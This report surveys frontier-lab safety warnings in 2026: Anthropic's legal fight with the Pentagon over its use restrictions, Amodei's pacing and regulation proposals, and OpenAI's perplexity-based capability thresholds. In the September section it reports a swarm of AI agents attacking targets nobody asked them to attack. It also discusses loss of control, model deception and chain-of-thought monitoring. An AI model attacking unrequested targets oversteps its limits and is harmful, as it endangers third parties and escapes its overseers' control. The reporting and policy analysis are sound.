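# AI lab safety warnings and the dispute between developers, the Pentagon and the White House

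## What lab safety warnings are and how they became a dispute with the government

AI lab safety warnings are public statements by the companies that build the most capable AI systems, or by their leaders or employees, that such systems pose a serious risk. The companies keep building these systems while warning about them. In 2026 one set of warnings led to an open break with the US government. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, refused to let the Department of Defense (the Pentagon, which the administration also calls the Department of War) use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon responded by designating Anthropic a supply chain risk, a formal finding that a supplier endangers national security. Anthropic sued twice, and at least one of the cases was still open in late November 2026.

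A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability anyone has reached so far. The term is relative. Harris and Cho, in *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, a briefing on the questions before Congress, define frontier models as the most advanced general-purpose models, so a company can drop out of the group by standing still. For a working list, one can take the companies whose unreleased models the Commerce Department examines: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI, according to Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?*

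### Four kinds of warning

The most familiar kind of warning is an essay or testimony by a company's leader. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that developers must slow the rate at which models improve (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei, 2026). The serious risks he named were loss of control over AI systems, their misuse for cyberattacks and bioterrorism, and economic disruption. Such essays are not binding, but in his second, on November 30, he also said that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models (*Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, Eadicicco, 2026). OpenAI's leader separately called for tighter rules the same day (*Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules*, Grande, 2026).

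Labs also publish findings about their own models, usually in a "system card", a document released with the model that describes the lab's tests. These findings can change how a model is released. In April 2026 Anthropic gave a model named Mythos Preview to about 50 partners and withheld it from everyone else because, the company said, the model was so capable at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. The only evidence for this motive is Anthropic's own statement, but an opponent of the company gave some support to its claim about the model's capability. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, told CNBC in May that Mythos had particular abilities in finding and patching such flaws. Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reprints his remarks.

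A use restriction, a contract term that forbids certain uses of a lab's model, is a less obvious kind of warning. Anthropic's terms for Pentagon work always ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Amodei told the Pentagon in emails that, based on Claude's training and testing, Anthropic did not believe the model was safe for either use, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing the restriction and cannot directly see how the Pentagon uses the model.

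Finally, staff warn through letters, resignations and, in this dispute, a court filing. On March 13, 2026, employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in their personal capacities. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse lists it in the docket for *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The brief is narrower than an open letter about AI risk because it supports one side of a lawsuit. Still, the signatories worked for Anthropic's competitors, and OpenAI had made its own deal with the Pentagon, so company interest does not explain well why they signed.

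### The risk claim, the policy claim and the refusal

These warnings combine risk claims, policy claims and refusals, which need separate arguments. A risk claim is a claim that a danger exists or is coming, and a policy claim is about what governments or companies should do. A refusal is a company's decision not to allow some use of its product, and it may rest on a risk claim, a moral view, or both.

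Amodei's September essay makes a claim about risk and then one about policy. Test results and incidents can support or weaken the risk claim. The policy claim also depends on whether slowing down would lead to useful safety work, and whether competitors who didn't slow down would cancel the gain. A reader can therefore believe the dangers are real but still think the remedy is bad. A company's refusal doesn't depend on either of these assumptions about the industry, because it covers only the company's own product.

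Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei and Anthropic's head of policy, Sarah Heck, on February 24, 2026. By Heck's account, which the government did not dispute in court, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns about surveillance and autonomous weapons "understandable". He then said that the Pentagon had many other vendors, who had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over it. Anthropic had until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept an "all lawful uses" clause, which lets the Pentagon use a model for anything the law permits. Hegseth may have called the concerns understandable only out of politeness, but he had no need to deny the risk, because he objected to a supplier making the decision.

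Other people cut the bundle in other places:

- David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said in May 2025 that loss of control and mass job loss were "legitimate things to worry about" but that there was no evidence for the level of alarm. By October he was accusing Anthropic of regulatory capture, meaning the shaping of regulation by a company to serve its own interest. The quotations come from Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), an article hostile to the company.
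- Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that a commercial race makes serious harm more likely, and rejects the idea that the industry should police itself.
- A Trump-aligned think tank cited Anthropic's own statements about the threat from frontier models in a filing that supported the Pentagon, as Foretek (2026), in *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*, reported. Here the risk claim serves as an argument against the company that made it.

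A company's right to refuse a sale is also largely accepted. Thayer (2026), defending the Pentagon for the America First Policy Institute in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, grants that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. Amodei offered to help move Claude off the Pentagon's systems. When Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures in March, she left the Pentagon free to switch to other AI providers (Lin, 2026). The dispute is over a supplier that keeps selling to the government but insists on its conditions, and over what the government may do to that supplier besides buying elsewhere.

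Both parties have blurred these distinctions. Michael's memorandum of March 2, which sets out the Pentagon's reasons for the designation, treats Anthropic's insistence on its terms and its "increasingly hostile" dealings with the press as stages of one growing security risk. Anthropic argued that giving up the restrictions would erode the purpose for which it was founded, which ties a contract term to the company's whole outlook on AI. Anthropic also has different reasons for each of the two restrictions. It objects to autonomous weapons because today's models are not reliable enough, an objection that a better model could in principle meet. It objects to mass surveillance as a violation of fundamental rights, however reliable the model is.

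### Who answers the warnings in Washington

The White House sets the administration's AI policy. In October 2026 President Trump chose Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, to coordinate it, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. Clayton leads a task force called the Super Intelligence Force; Trump has ordered agencies to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". Michael represents the Pentagon on the task force, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office*. The White House has mostly relied on voluntary measures in dealing with the labs. On September 29 six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes the news site Semafor, which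 called the accord "nonbinding". The White House also finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August but had still not published it in September, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

The Pentagon comes to the matter as a customer. It writes contract terms, and it can exclude a supplier.

The Commerce Department can act on a warning in two ways. It can use export controls to restrict who may use a model, as it did with two Anthropic models for eighteen days in June 2026. It can also test models through its Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which evaluates labs' models before release, often with the safeguards reduced or removed. In May 2026 the centre, then still called CAISI, reported a total of more than 40 evaluations. It is the office best placed to check a lab's risk claims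 independently, but Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) describes it as having no permanent leader, no recent published research, and a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Two unnamed former officials also told the AP that the White House had asked CAISSI's officials to report informally to one of its offices.

Congress wrote both statutes the Pentagon invoked against Anthropic, 10 U.S.C. § 3252 and 41 U.S.C. § 4713, and in August 2026 it began to ask why the testing centre had stopped publishing. The courts have split on whether the government kept within those statutes and the Constitution, and their rulings don't settle how dangerous frontier models are. Lin struck down the designation under § 3252, while the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the one under § 4713. Steptoe's *D.C.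 Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), a law firm's note, attributes the difference to whether each statute requires a hostile motive.

### From the 2023 statements to the designation

In 2023 the labs and the government were largely on the same side. On May 16 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that AI could go badly wrong and proposed a federal agency to license the most capable models. Two weeks later the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all signed. The statement contained almost nothing about policy, which probably made it easier for rivals to sign together. In July seven companies, including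 Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, made voluntary commitments to the Biden White House, with no enforcement mechanism, to test models before release and share information about risks.

Biden followed in October with an executive order on safe, secure and trustworthy AI, and the Commerce Department set up an AI Safety Institute. Republicans campaigned against this approach, and their 2024 platform promised to repeal a "dangerous executive order that hinders AI innovation", as quoted in The National's *US government AI oversight body removes word 'safety' from its name* (2026). Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. Later that year, the administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, dropping the word "safety". FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* discusses this change alongside an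 AI Action Plan focused on promoting development.

In 2025 the administration mainly rejected the policy claim. The renamed centre kept testing models for "demonstrable risks", including chemical and biological weapons. The new policy did not at first affect use restrictions. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million with both restrictions in force, and its counterintelligence agency had cleared the company for Top Secret work after 18 months of vetting. Officials did not demand the "all lawful uses" clause until the fall, during talks about putting Claude on the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform, and the refusal then became part of the dispute as well.

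The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California gives two dates for the designation, February 27 and March 3, 2026. Press accounts often give only the month of March, as *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* in the Romanian newspaper Adevărul does. On February 27, Hegseth announced on X that he was directing the Pentagon to designate Anthropic and barred military contractors, effective immediately, from any commercial dealings with it. The court treated that post as a separate government action. Hegseth made the formal determinations under both statutes on March 3, and Anthropic received notice the next day. Anthropic (2026) stated in its appeal brief that it did not receive the written determination in that case until March 19. The sequence matters to the lawsuits because Michael's memorandum of reasons came three days after Hegseth's announcement.

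| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Oct 2025 | Sacks accuses Anthropic of regulatory capture through "fear-mongering" | Freedom Bunker |
| Jan 9, 2026 | Hegseth orders an "any lawful use" term into all Pentagon AI contracts | U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California |
| Feb 27, 2026 | Trump orders agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology; Hegseth announces the designation | Harris and Cho |
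| Mar 3, 2026 | Hegseth makes the formal determinations under both statutes | Steptoe |
| Mar 9, 2026 | Anthropic files two lawsuits | Harris and Cho |
| Mar 26, 2026 | Lin temporarily blocks the § 3252 designation and Trump's directive | Harris and Cho |
| Apr 2026 | Anthropic limits Mythos Preview to about 50 partners | Harris and Cho |
| Jun 12, 2026 | Commerce imposes export controls on two Anthropic models, lifted June 30 | Harris and Cho |
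| Aug 27, 2026 | Lin strikes down the § 3252 designation | Harris and Cho |
| Sept 12, 2026 | Amodei calls for a slower pace of AI development | Amodei |
| Sept 25, 2026 | The D.C. Circuit upholds the § 4713 designation | Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse |
| Sept 29, 2026 | Six companies sign the nonbinding White House accord | Political Wire |
| Oct 13, 2026 | Anthropic asks the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case | Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse |
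| Nov 19, 2026 | Anthropic lists its shares on the Nasdaq exchange | Adevărul |
| Nov 30, 2026 | Amodei announces a pause in general releases of new advanced models | Eadicicco |
| Dec 3, 2026 | The task force and the companies set the accord's first deadlines | Political Wire |

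## Anthropic's case for public warnings and binding rules

Dario Amodei set out Anthropic's case in four essays between January and November 2026. In the first, he asked for laws requiring AI companies to disclose their risks, and by the last he was asking for a government agency that could stop a training run. The remedies he proposed changed much more than the dangers he described.

### January and June: from disclosure to mandatory tests

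In "The Adolescence of Technology", published on January 26, Amodei wrote that humanity was entering a "rite of passage" and doubted that its institutions were ready for the power it was about to get (quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, 2026). His requests to legislators were modest by comparison, and he said the right place to start was "transparency legislation" (quoted in SiliconANGLE, 2026). He wanted lighter rules for smaller companies, and he said the search for evidence of danger must be honest enough to find a lack of danger too, according to Lawfare. He also warned against "doomerism", meaning both the belief that disaster is inevitable and a quasi-religious way of talking about the risk.

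In *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*, Kahn (2026) recommended the essay more for its remedies than for its warnings. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, objected in *On The Adolescence of Technology* that Amodei caricatured people more worried than he was and asked for too little.

In June, Amodei explained in *Policy on the AI Exponential* why his earlier requests had been modest. In 2023 and 2024, Anthropic expected that AI might one day help someone make biological weapons or escape human control, but did not know what form the dangers would take or how to test for them. A law written that early would probably have required the wrong things. He cited the company's own safety policy as evidence that the least important requirements on a fixed list can take up 95% of the compliance work, while some of the biggest risks are missing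 from the list. A statute is also harder to rewrite than a company's voluntary policy. Anthropic therefore supported disclosure laws in California, New York and Illinois, hoping that the evidence they produced would help legislators write narrower rules later.

Amodei changed his mind about the timing because of Mythos Preview, the model that Anthropic withheld from general release in April. He took its skill at finding software vulnerabilities as proof that AI models now have strategic consequences for nations. He added that biological risks might soon follow, and serious risks from AI acting on its own not long after. Mythos was direct evidence only for the cyber risk, and the other two were forecasts.

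In June Amodei proposed regulating frontier models roughly as the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft. A qualified third party would test each model above a certain size for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could then block or reverse the release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) led with that power. Amodei limited it to the four risks and asked for protections against political favouritism. He also wrote that the most powerful systems might soon resemble nuclear materials more than aircraft, which would justify harsher measures, but he did not want to legislate for that yet.

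Anthropic published a detailed framework with the essay. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, it would cover developers who train a model with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. Those developers would have to publish a risk report at least every six months and report serious incidents within 15 days. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) objects that a 10^25 threshold in sample legislation Anthropic circulated in Congress would cover models a hundred times smaller than the most advanced ones, which now take about 10^27 operations. In the June framework, at least, the revenue and spending tests would still exclude most small companies.

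In the same essay, Amodei defended warning the public about AI's risks. Replying to people in the industry who think AI has a marketing problem, he argued that people worry because they correctly see that the risks are real. He said that an AI company's leader has a duty to be open about those risks, and that the resulting public concern is democratic accountability at work. This defence depends on the risk claims being right, since false warnings would mislead voters.

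Amodei also proposed legislation based on the two restrictions in dispute with the Pentagon. He wants to ban the use of fully autonomous weapons inside the United States and stop the government from buying Americans' data from private companies for bulk analysis. He accepts that there is a legitimate case for using such weapons abroad, provided that their use is subject to courts, legislation and senior officers. Anthropic's contract was stricter and ruled out lethal autonomous warfare altogether. The two positions are compatible if the contract term reflects how unreliable today's models are and the proposed law is meant to last. Amodei also wrote that AI will soon be too capable for anyone to entrust it fully to governments or companies.

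### September: why slow down

By September Amodei no longer thought that testing finished models was enough. He gave two reasons in "We Must Pace the Frontier". He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The other reason was the Hugging Face incident in July, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable but equally misaligned swarm could do catastrophic damage.

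When an open letter called for a six-month pause in 2023, Amodei thought a slowdown made little sense because he did not see what researchers would do with the extra time. Models could not yet act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, and he compared studying their alignment to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Current models show the behaviour that safety researchers want to understand, and he now thinks one or two extra years spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. Pacing, as he uses the term, allows training to continue, but companies would have to take enough time to make each model safe, and outsiders would confirm that they had.

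The plan had three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives embedded evaluators, outside assessors with lasting and employee-like access, the means to check its safety practices. Anthropic committed itself to this at once, without waiting for the others.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei noted that some of this coordination is legally difficult and would need the government's support.
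3. The United States and other democracies seek agreement with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

A single company can take the first step alone, but the second needs the consent of the industry and the third needs the consent of rival states. Embedded evaluators come first because without them nobody could tell whether a company was keeping a promise to slow down. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reported that Amodei also wanted companies to start setting voluntary standards in the meantime, because legislation takes time.

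### What the argument rests on

The most basic premise of Anthropic's case is that people can change the size of the risk. In his November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. Safeguards determine whether criminals can misuse a model, and careful training and inspection help determine whether its developers keep control of it. With the right choices, he writes, the risks can become very small. If this premise were false, slowing down would only postpone a disaster. Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts it without ever arguing for it. The examples show that effort can reduce some risks in today's models, but not that the same methods will control much more capable ones.

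Amodei also holds that AI capabilities are advancing faster than safety work. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found in November that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR estimated that research done by AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the speedup, although Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR thought most informative. These findings don't measure how fast safety work is progressing.

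He argues for binding law because voluntary restraint fails if a single company defects. One careless developer could endanger the public however careful the others are, so he wants compliance to be compulsory, as it is in aviation and medicine, Diario TI reports. He still believes in example and persuasion, and describes Anthropic's strategy as a "race to the top" on safety, but he no longer thinks this is enough.

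Finally, Amodei insists that authoritarian states must not lead in AI. In June he compared a nation three years behind its rival to an army of medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. He also feared that AI could make repression permanent. This premise is in tension with the argument that one reckless American lab can defeat a voluntary agreement by defecting, because by the same reasoning a reckless Chinese lab can defeat an American law. His answer, discussed below, combines export controls with diplomacy.

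### The five principles of November

The November essay is an outline of legislation for frontier companies. Its five principles, as Diario TI and Hot Air summarise them, are:

1. Risk assessments: a company assesses a new frontier model before training it or using it internally, as well as before releasing it, and discloses serious incidents.
2. Testing and auditing: government agencies, or private organisations that they license, test each model for dangers to national security, including biological and cyber risks and loss of control. The government may block the model if the risk is unacceptable.
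3. Embedded evaluators: every frontier company must admit them, on the pattern of bank supervision.
4. A speed limit on recursive self-improvement: a company must wait before it uses a new model to help build the next one.
5. Pacing: an agency blocks models that pass set levels of capability until their developers meet matching requirements for safety and security.

In June Amodei wanted the government to be able to block a model's release. In November he proposed extending that power to training and internal use. The September argument leads almost unavoidably to this extension. If the main danger is AI that speeds up AI development, much of that danger arises inside the lab before release, and a pre-release test would come too late.

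### How the waiting period would work

In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic defines recursive self-improvement as an AI system designing and developing its own successor fully autonomously, and says that it has not reached that point. Amodei called the full form "dangerous and ill-advised" for any company. He does not object in principle to using AI as a research assistant, which Anthropic does every day, and he intends the waiting period to keep that assistance from turning into full automation.

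A company that finished training a model significantly more capable than its predecessor would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the capabilities of future frontier models. During that time, researchers could keep working with the old model and use the new one for safety and security work. They would also have time to study the new model before it influenced the design of the next. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait. Amodei compares the wait to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor.

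If every model must wait 90 days before it works on its successor, at most four models a year can each help build the next. A 60-day wait raises the limit to six, and the 14-day wait that Anthropic has adopted for itself raises it to 26. Amodei admits that 14 days is much less than he wants in law. These limits hardly matter today, because building a frontier model takes months, but they would matter if AI shortened the work to weeks, which Amodei fears. He defends the 14-day wait by arguing that even a limited delay keeps a new model from starting on the next generation immediately, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*.

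The wait limits how often improvements can feed back into research, but not how large each improvement is. It also depends on the words "significantly more capable", so a company could try to avoid it by making several small advances, none of which counted as significant. The exemption for safety work would need policing too, because a better method for training a model to follow instructions can also make the model more useful for research.

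### How a capability threshold would block training

The fifth principle gives the government a broader power than the second. Under the second, an agency would have to find that a particular model presents an unacceptable risk, while the fifth would let it set capability levels in advance and specify the safety and security each level requires. Hypothetically, the agency might decide that any model able to complete a month-long research project alone must be protected against theft by a foreign state. A company could not train or deploy such a model until it had those protections, even if nobody had shown that the model was about to cause harm.

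Amodei prefers this method to a cap on computing power. In June, Anthropic proposed moving from computing thresholds to capability thresholds over time, partly because the computing power needed for a dangerous model will probably fall. A fixed cap would then miss some dangerous models. But a regulator can estimate the computing power of a training run before it begins. To block training based on capability, the agency would have to rely on forecasts or test unfinished versions during the run. Amodei proposes no specific levels, but he welcomed OpenAI's suggestion of using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as a step towards a common measure of capability.

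Amodei names CAISSI for the job, but the agency currently has few resources for it. Officials might also use the power unfairly. Amodei asked in June for safeguards against arbitrary decisions, and his November outline makes blocking subject to a defined administrative process. Brivael Le Pogam, a founder of an AI video company, was therefore too harsh when he complained, according to Freedom Bunker, that Amodei wrote at length about aligning AI and said nothing about aligning the regulators. Still, Anthropic has good reason to know how much the details matter, because the government that would hold this power had already designated the company a supply chain risk and put export controls on two of its models.

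### Why export controls go with pacing

Amodei estimates, according to Freedom Bunker, that the leading American labs are usually only a few months apart and that their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to twelve months. A 90-day wait is half of a six-month lead. The actual loss would be smaller, because American researchers would keep working with their older models, but it could recur with every generation of models. Export controls are supposed to offset this loss. If China can't buy the best chips or the machines that make them, its labs advance more slowly, and American labs have more time to be cautious.

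He therefore supports three bills on chips (MATCH, AI OVERWATCH and Chip Security). He also wants to limit China's remote use of foreign data centres and stop the theft of American models. In June he included these measures in a larger plan for a coalition of democracies that would share chips among its members, withhold them from adversaries, and gradually attract other countries.

Critics reply that the proposed law would bind only American companies. Freedom Bunker points to a Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, that came within 0.6 points of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on one index in November. If that result reflects general ability, the American lead is smaller than Amodei supposes, though one index is weak evidence. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues, in Amodei's favour, that a slower American frontier would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have less capable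 American models to draw on.

The controls may also make the third step of the September plan harder. China's foreign ministry responded to the September essay by criticising "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", and the state-run Global Times called it a "Cold War playbook". Mowshowitz, who supports export controls, had already objected to such adversarial framing in January. Amodei evidently thinks Washington can restrict China and negotiate with it at the same time, and he praised the White House for setting up a hotline with Beijing for AI incidents.

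### A federal floor for the states

Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states may exceed in most areas. His opposition to blocking state laws goes back to June 2025, when Republicans proposed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI. He called the ban "too blunt" because AI was moving so fast, CNA's *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'* reported, and objected that it would have stopped the states without setting any national policy. In November he argued that urgency still favours a minimum that states can exceed, even when Congress offers national rules. He added that a company that complies with the new law should remain liable for harm it causes through carelessness.

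The industry argues for a single standard on the grounds that conflicting state rules are costly, especially for small businesses. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Matt Schruers, who heads a trade association of technology companies, made this argument at a debate in December. At the same debate, Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, objected to a proposal to block state laws for three years, a period he called "a lifetime in AI". Amodei also points to speed, arguing that if Congress gets the rules wrong or falls behind, states can act before it returns to the subject.

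Anthropic's lobbying has been less consistent. A draft bill that the company shared with Congress, and that leaked in October, would have overridden significant parts of state law, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company whom Amodei answered at length, complained that the draft also seemed to make it very hard for the government to block a model. Anthropic's draft and its chief executive's essay therefore took different positions within about two months. Meanwhile, Congress was moving towards a federal minimum standard. On November 19, Representative Lori Trahan announced that the FRONTIER Act, a House bill on the largest models, would be rewritten to preserve stronger state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

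### The objection that the proposals are too weak

Mowshowitz has made this objection to each stage of the argument that he reviewed. In *AI #173*, he called the June essay "soft-pedaling" and the duties in Anthropic's framework unambitious. He supports most of the November principles, including the federal floor, but doubts that they would bind a company that wanted to evade them. He expects that such a company could comply on paper with a requirement for risk reports. His example is Anthropic, which wrote one safety framework to comply with California's law and kept another as its real policy. Tests and audits have the same weakness unless somebody acts on bad results. Amodei's blocking power is meant to ensure that somebody does, but its effect depends largely on how high the bar for using it would be.

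Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban superintelligent AI permanently, and Casar responded to the November essay by writing that Congress must ban AI "too powerful for humans to control", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. On this view, slowing development is not enough, because it would still lead to a system that humans cannot control.

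Amodei had replied to such demands in the essay itself, writing that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons were that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that its benefits are great, and that it can be built safely. If Anthropic ever ceased to believe that AI could be built safely, it would stop.

The first reason is much stronger against a pause by the United States alone than against one that China joined. Mowshowitz therefore wants Amodei to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause that included everyone. If not, his case would rest on the other two reasons. The benefits wouldn't be enough on their own, because Casar and Sanders want to ban systems that nobody can control, and nobody could rely on such a system to deliver benefits. His case would therefore depend on the belief that developers can make very powerful AI safe.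 Amodei has not said what evidence would change his mind about that, so outsiders can't tell when his promise to stop would take effect.

In practice, a strict version of his fifth principle could have nearly the same effect as the ban. If an agency required proof of human control for models above some level of capability, and no company could supply it, nobody could lawfully train those models. That restriction would end when a company met the requirement, while the ban would last until Congress repealed it.

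## Where OpenAI, Google, xAI, Meta and Nvidia stand

The leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI accept much of Anthropic's claim about AI risk. Meta accepts less of it, and Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects most of it. The companies differ more on policy, partly because some of them have said little about it. OpenAI has published several documents on what governments and labs should do, while Elon Musk's best-known policy statement is only three words long. All five companies signed the nonbinding White House accord, but signing it doesn't show what they would accept as law.

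### OpenAI's call for mandatory rules

On September 14, Sam Altman said AI progress could go very badly if people lost control of the future to AI, or if power became concentrated in a single person or company, according to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026). A few days earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had called for extreme caution. He said no lab had solved alignment, the problem of making a model pursue the goals its developers intend, well enough to keep scaling at full speed, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*. His judgement is harder to dismiss as an attack on rivals because it covers OpenAI's own models. In July, 1,134 employees of AI labs had asked the government to build the means to pace development.

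On September 9, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, wrote that "AI-accelerated AI development demands more than voluntary commitments" and asked Congress to act before it adjourned in December. The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* lists common testing standards, independent assessments, cybersecurity protections and incident reporting among the requirements he wanted. He also proposed evaluation gates that a model would have to pass before deployment (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*). The rules would depend on what a model can do. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reglas federales obligatorias para la seguridad de la IA avanzada* (2026), OpenAI also wanted to define what would justify slowing or stopping work on a system that nobody could adequately secure.

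NDTV's *In Shift, OpenAI Calls For US Regulations On Most Powerful AI Models* described this as a reversal. OpenAI had opposed separate state rules but now endorsed four California bills, including some it had lobbied against. The company said it had reconsidered after the recent jump in capabilities. The bills are modest. SB 813, for example, sets criteria for designating independent evaluators but does not require any developer to hire one, Diario TI notes. The federal request was far more demanding, though Lehane did not tie it to a particular bill. OpenAI has also backed a measure that would require outside reviews of AI models, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

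On September 12, Altman agreed with Amodei that "we need to pace the frontier" and said OpenAI had been discussing this for weeks, The Indian Express reported. He also promised to match Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators.

### A proposed unit for pacing

Any agreement to slow down needs some way of measuring how far each lab has got. On November 22, in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki proposed perplexity. A language model reads text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word, and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Its log-perplexity over a text of N tokens is

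log-perplexity = −(1/N) × Σ log p(token i | all earlier tokens)

where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually followed. A lower score means better prediction. On OpenAI's main test set, which consists of its internal code, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A recent model at about 0.76 began producing what Pachocki calls groundbreaking results on open problems in mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, the usual choice, GPT-3.5 gave the correct token a probability of about 37% (as a geometric mean) and the recent model about 47%.

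Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" at scores between 0.68 and 0.70, which would correspond to about 50%, but he does not know what they will be. He says it was also unclear beforehand that the earlier capabilities would appear where they did. A regulator could therefore use the score as a sign that new capabilities were likely, but would still have to find out whether they were dangerous.

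Pachocki wants the labs to agree on a first limit and on what they must achieve before anyone crosses it. His example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which developers check on a model by reading the reasoning it writes out before answering. He considers this urgent because he thinks AI could start producing a rush of discoveries about pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns from a very large body of text, as soon as 2027, much as it did in mathematics. He doubts that alignment and monitoring would improve fast enough to keep up. He gave neither a value nor a date for the limit, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*.

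A major weakness of the measure is that it does not capture what a model gains after pretraining. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores although almost three years separate them. If the labs had set a limit just past GPT-4's score in 2023, most of the progress of those years might have stayed within it. Pachocki concedes this, and also that different labs' scores are hard to compare because the labs use different data. Outsiders can't check OpenAI's figures, since the test set is private code. But Mowshowitz also quotes a METR employee, posting as Tenobrus, who considers perplexity a much better basis for pacing than computing power alone, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using computing power more efficiently. OpenAI proposes to use perplexity only alongside other tests.

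### The Altman and Brockman essay

Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, used this measure in their essay of November 30, *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed two principles for standards that the labs would share:

- Developers should limit how intelligent superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limit could rise as confidence in safety techniques increases and as human capabilities grow.
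- Developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. At the first threshold, the main test should be whether people can still monitor the models.

Five days earlier, Mills (2026) had already reported a dispute over whether people should willingly step aside for AI, in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*. Amodei called the claims about human free will "absurd", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). Altman and Brockman did not name Anthropic, but their emphasis on human control was relevant to that dispute.

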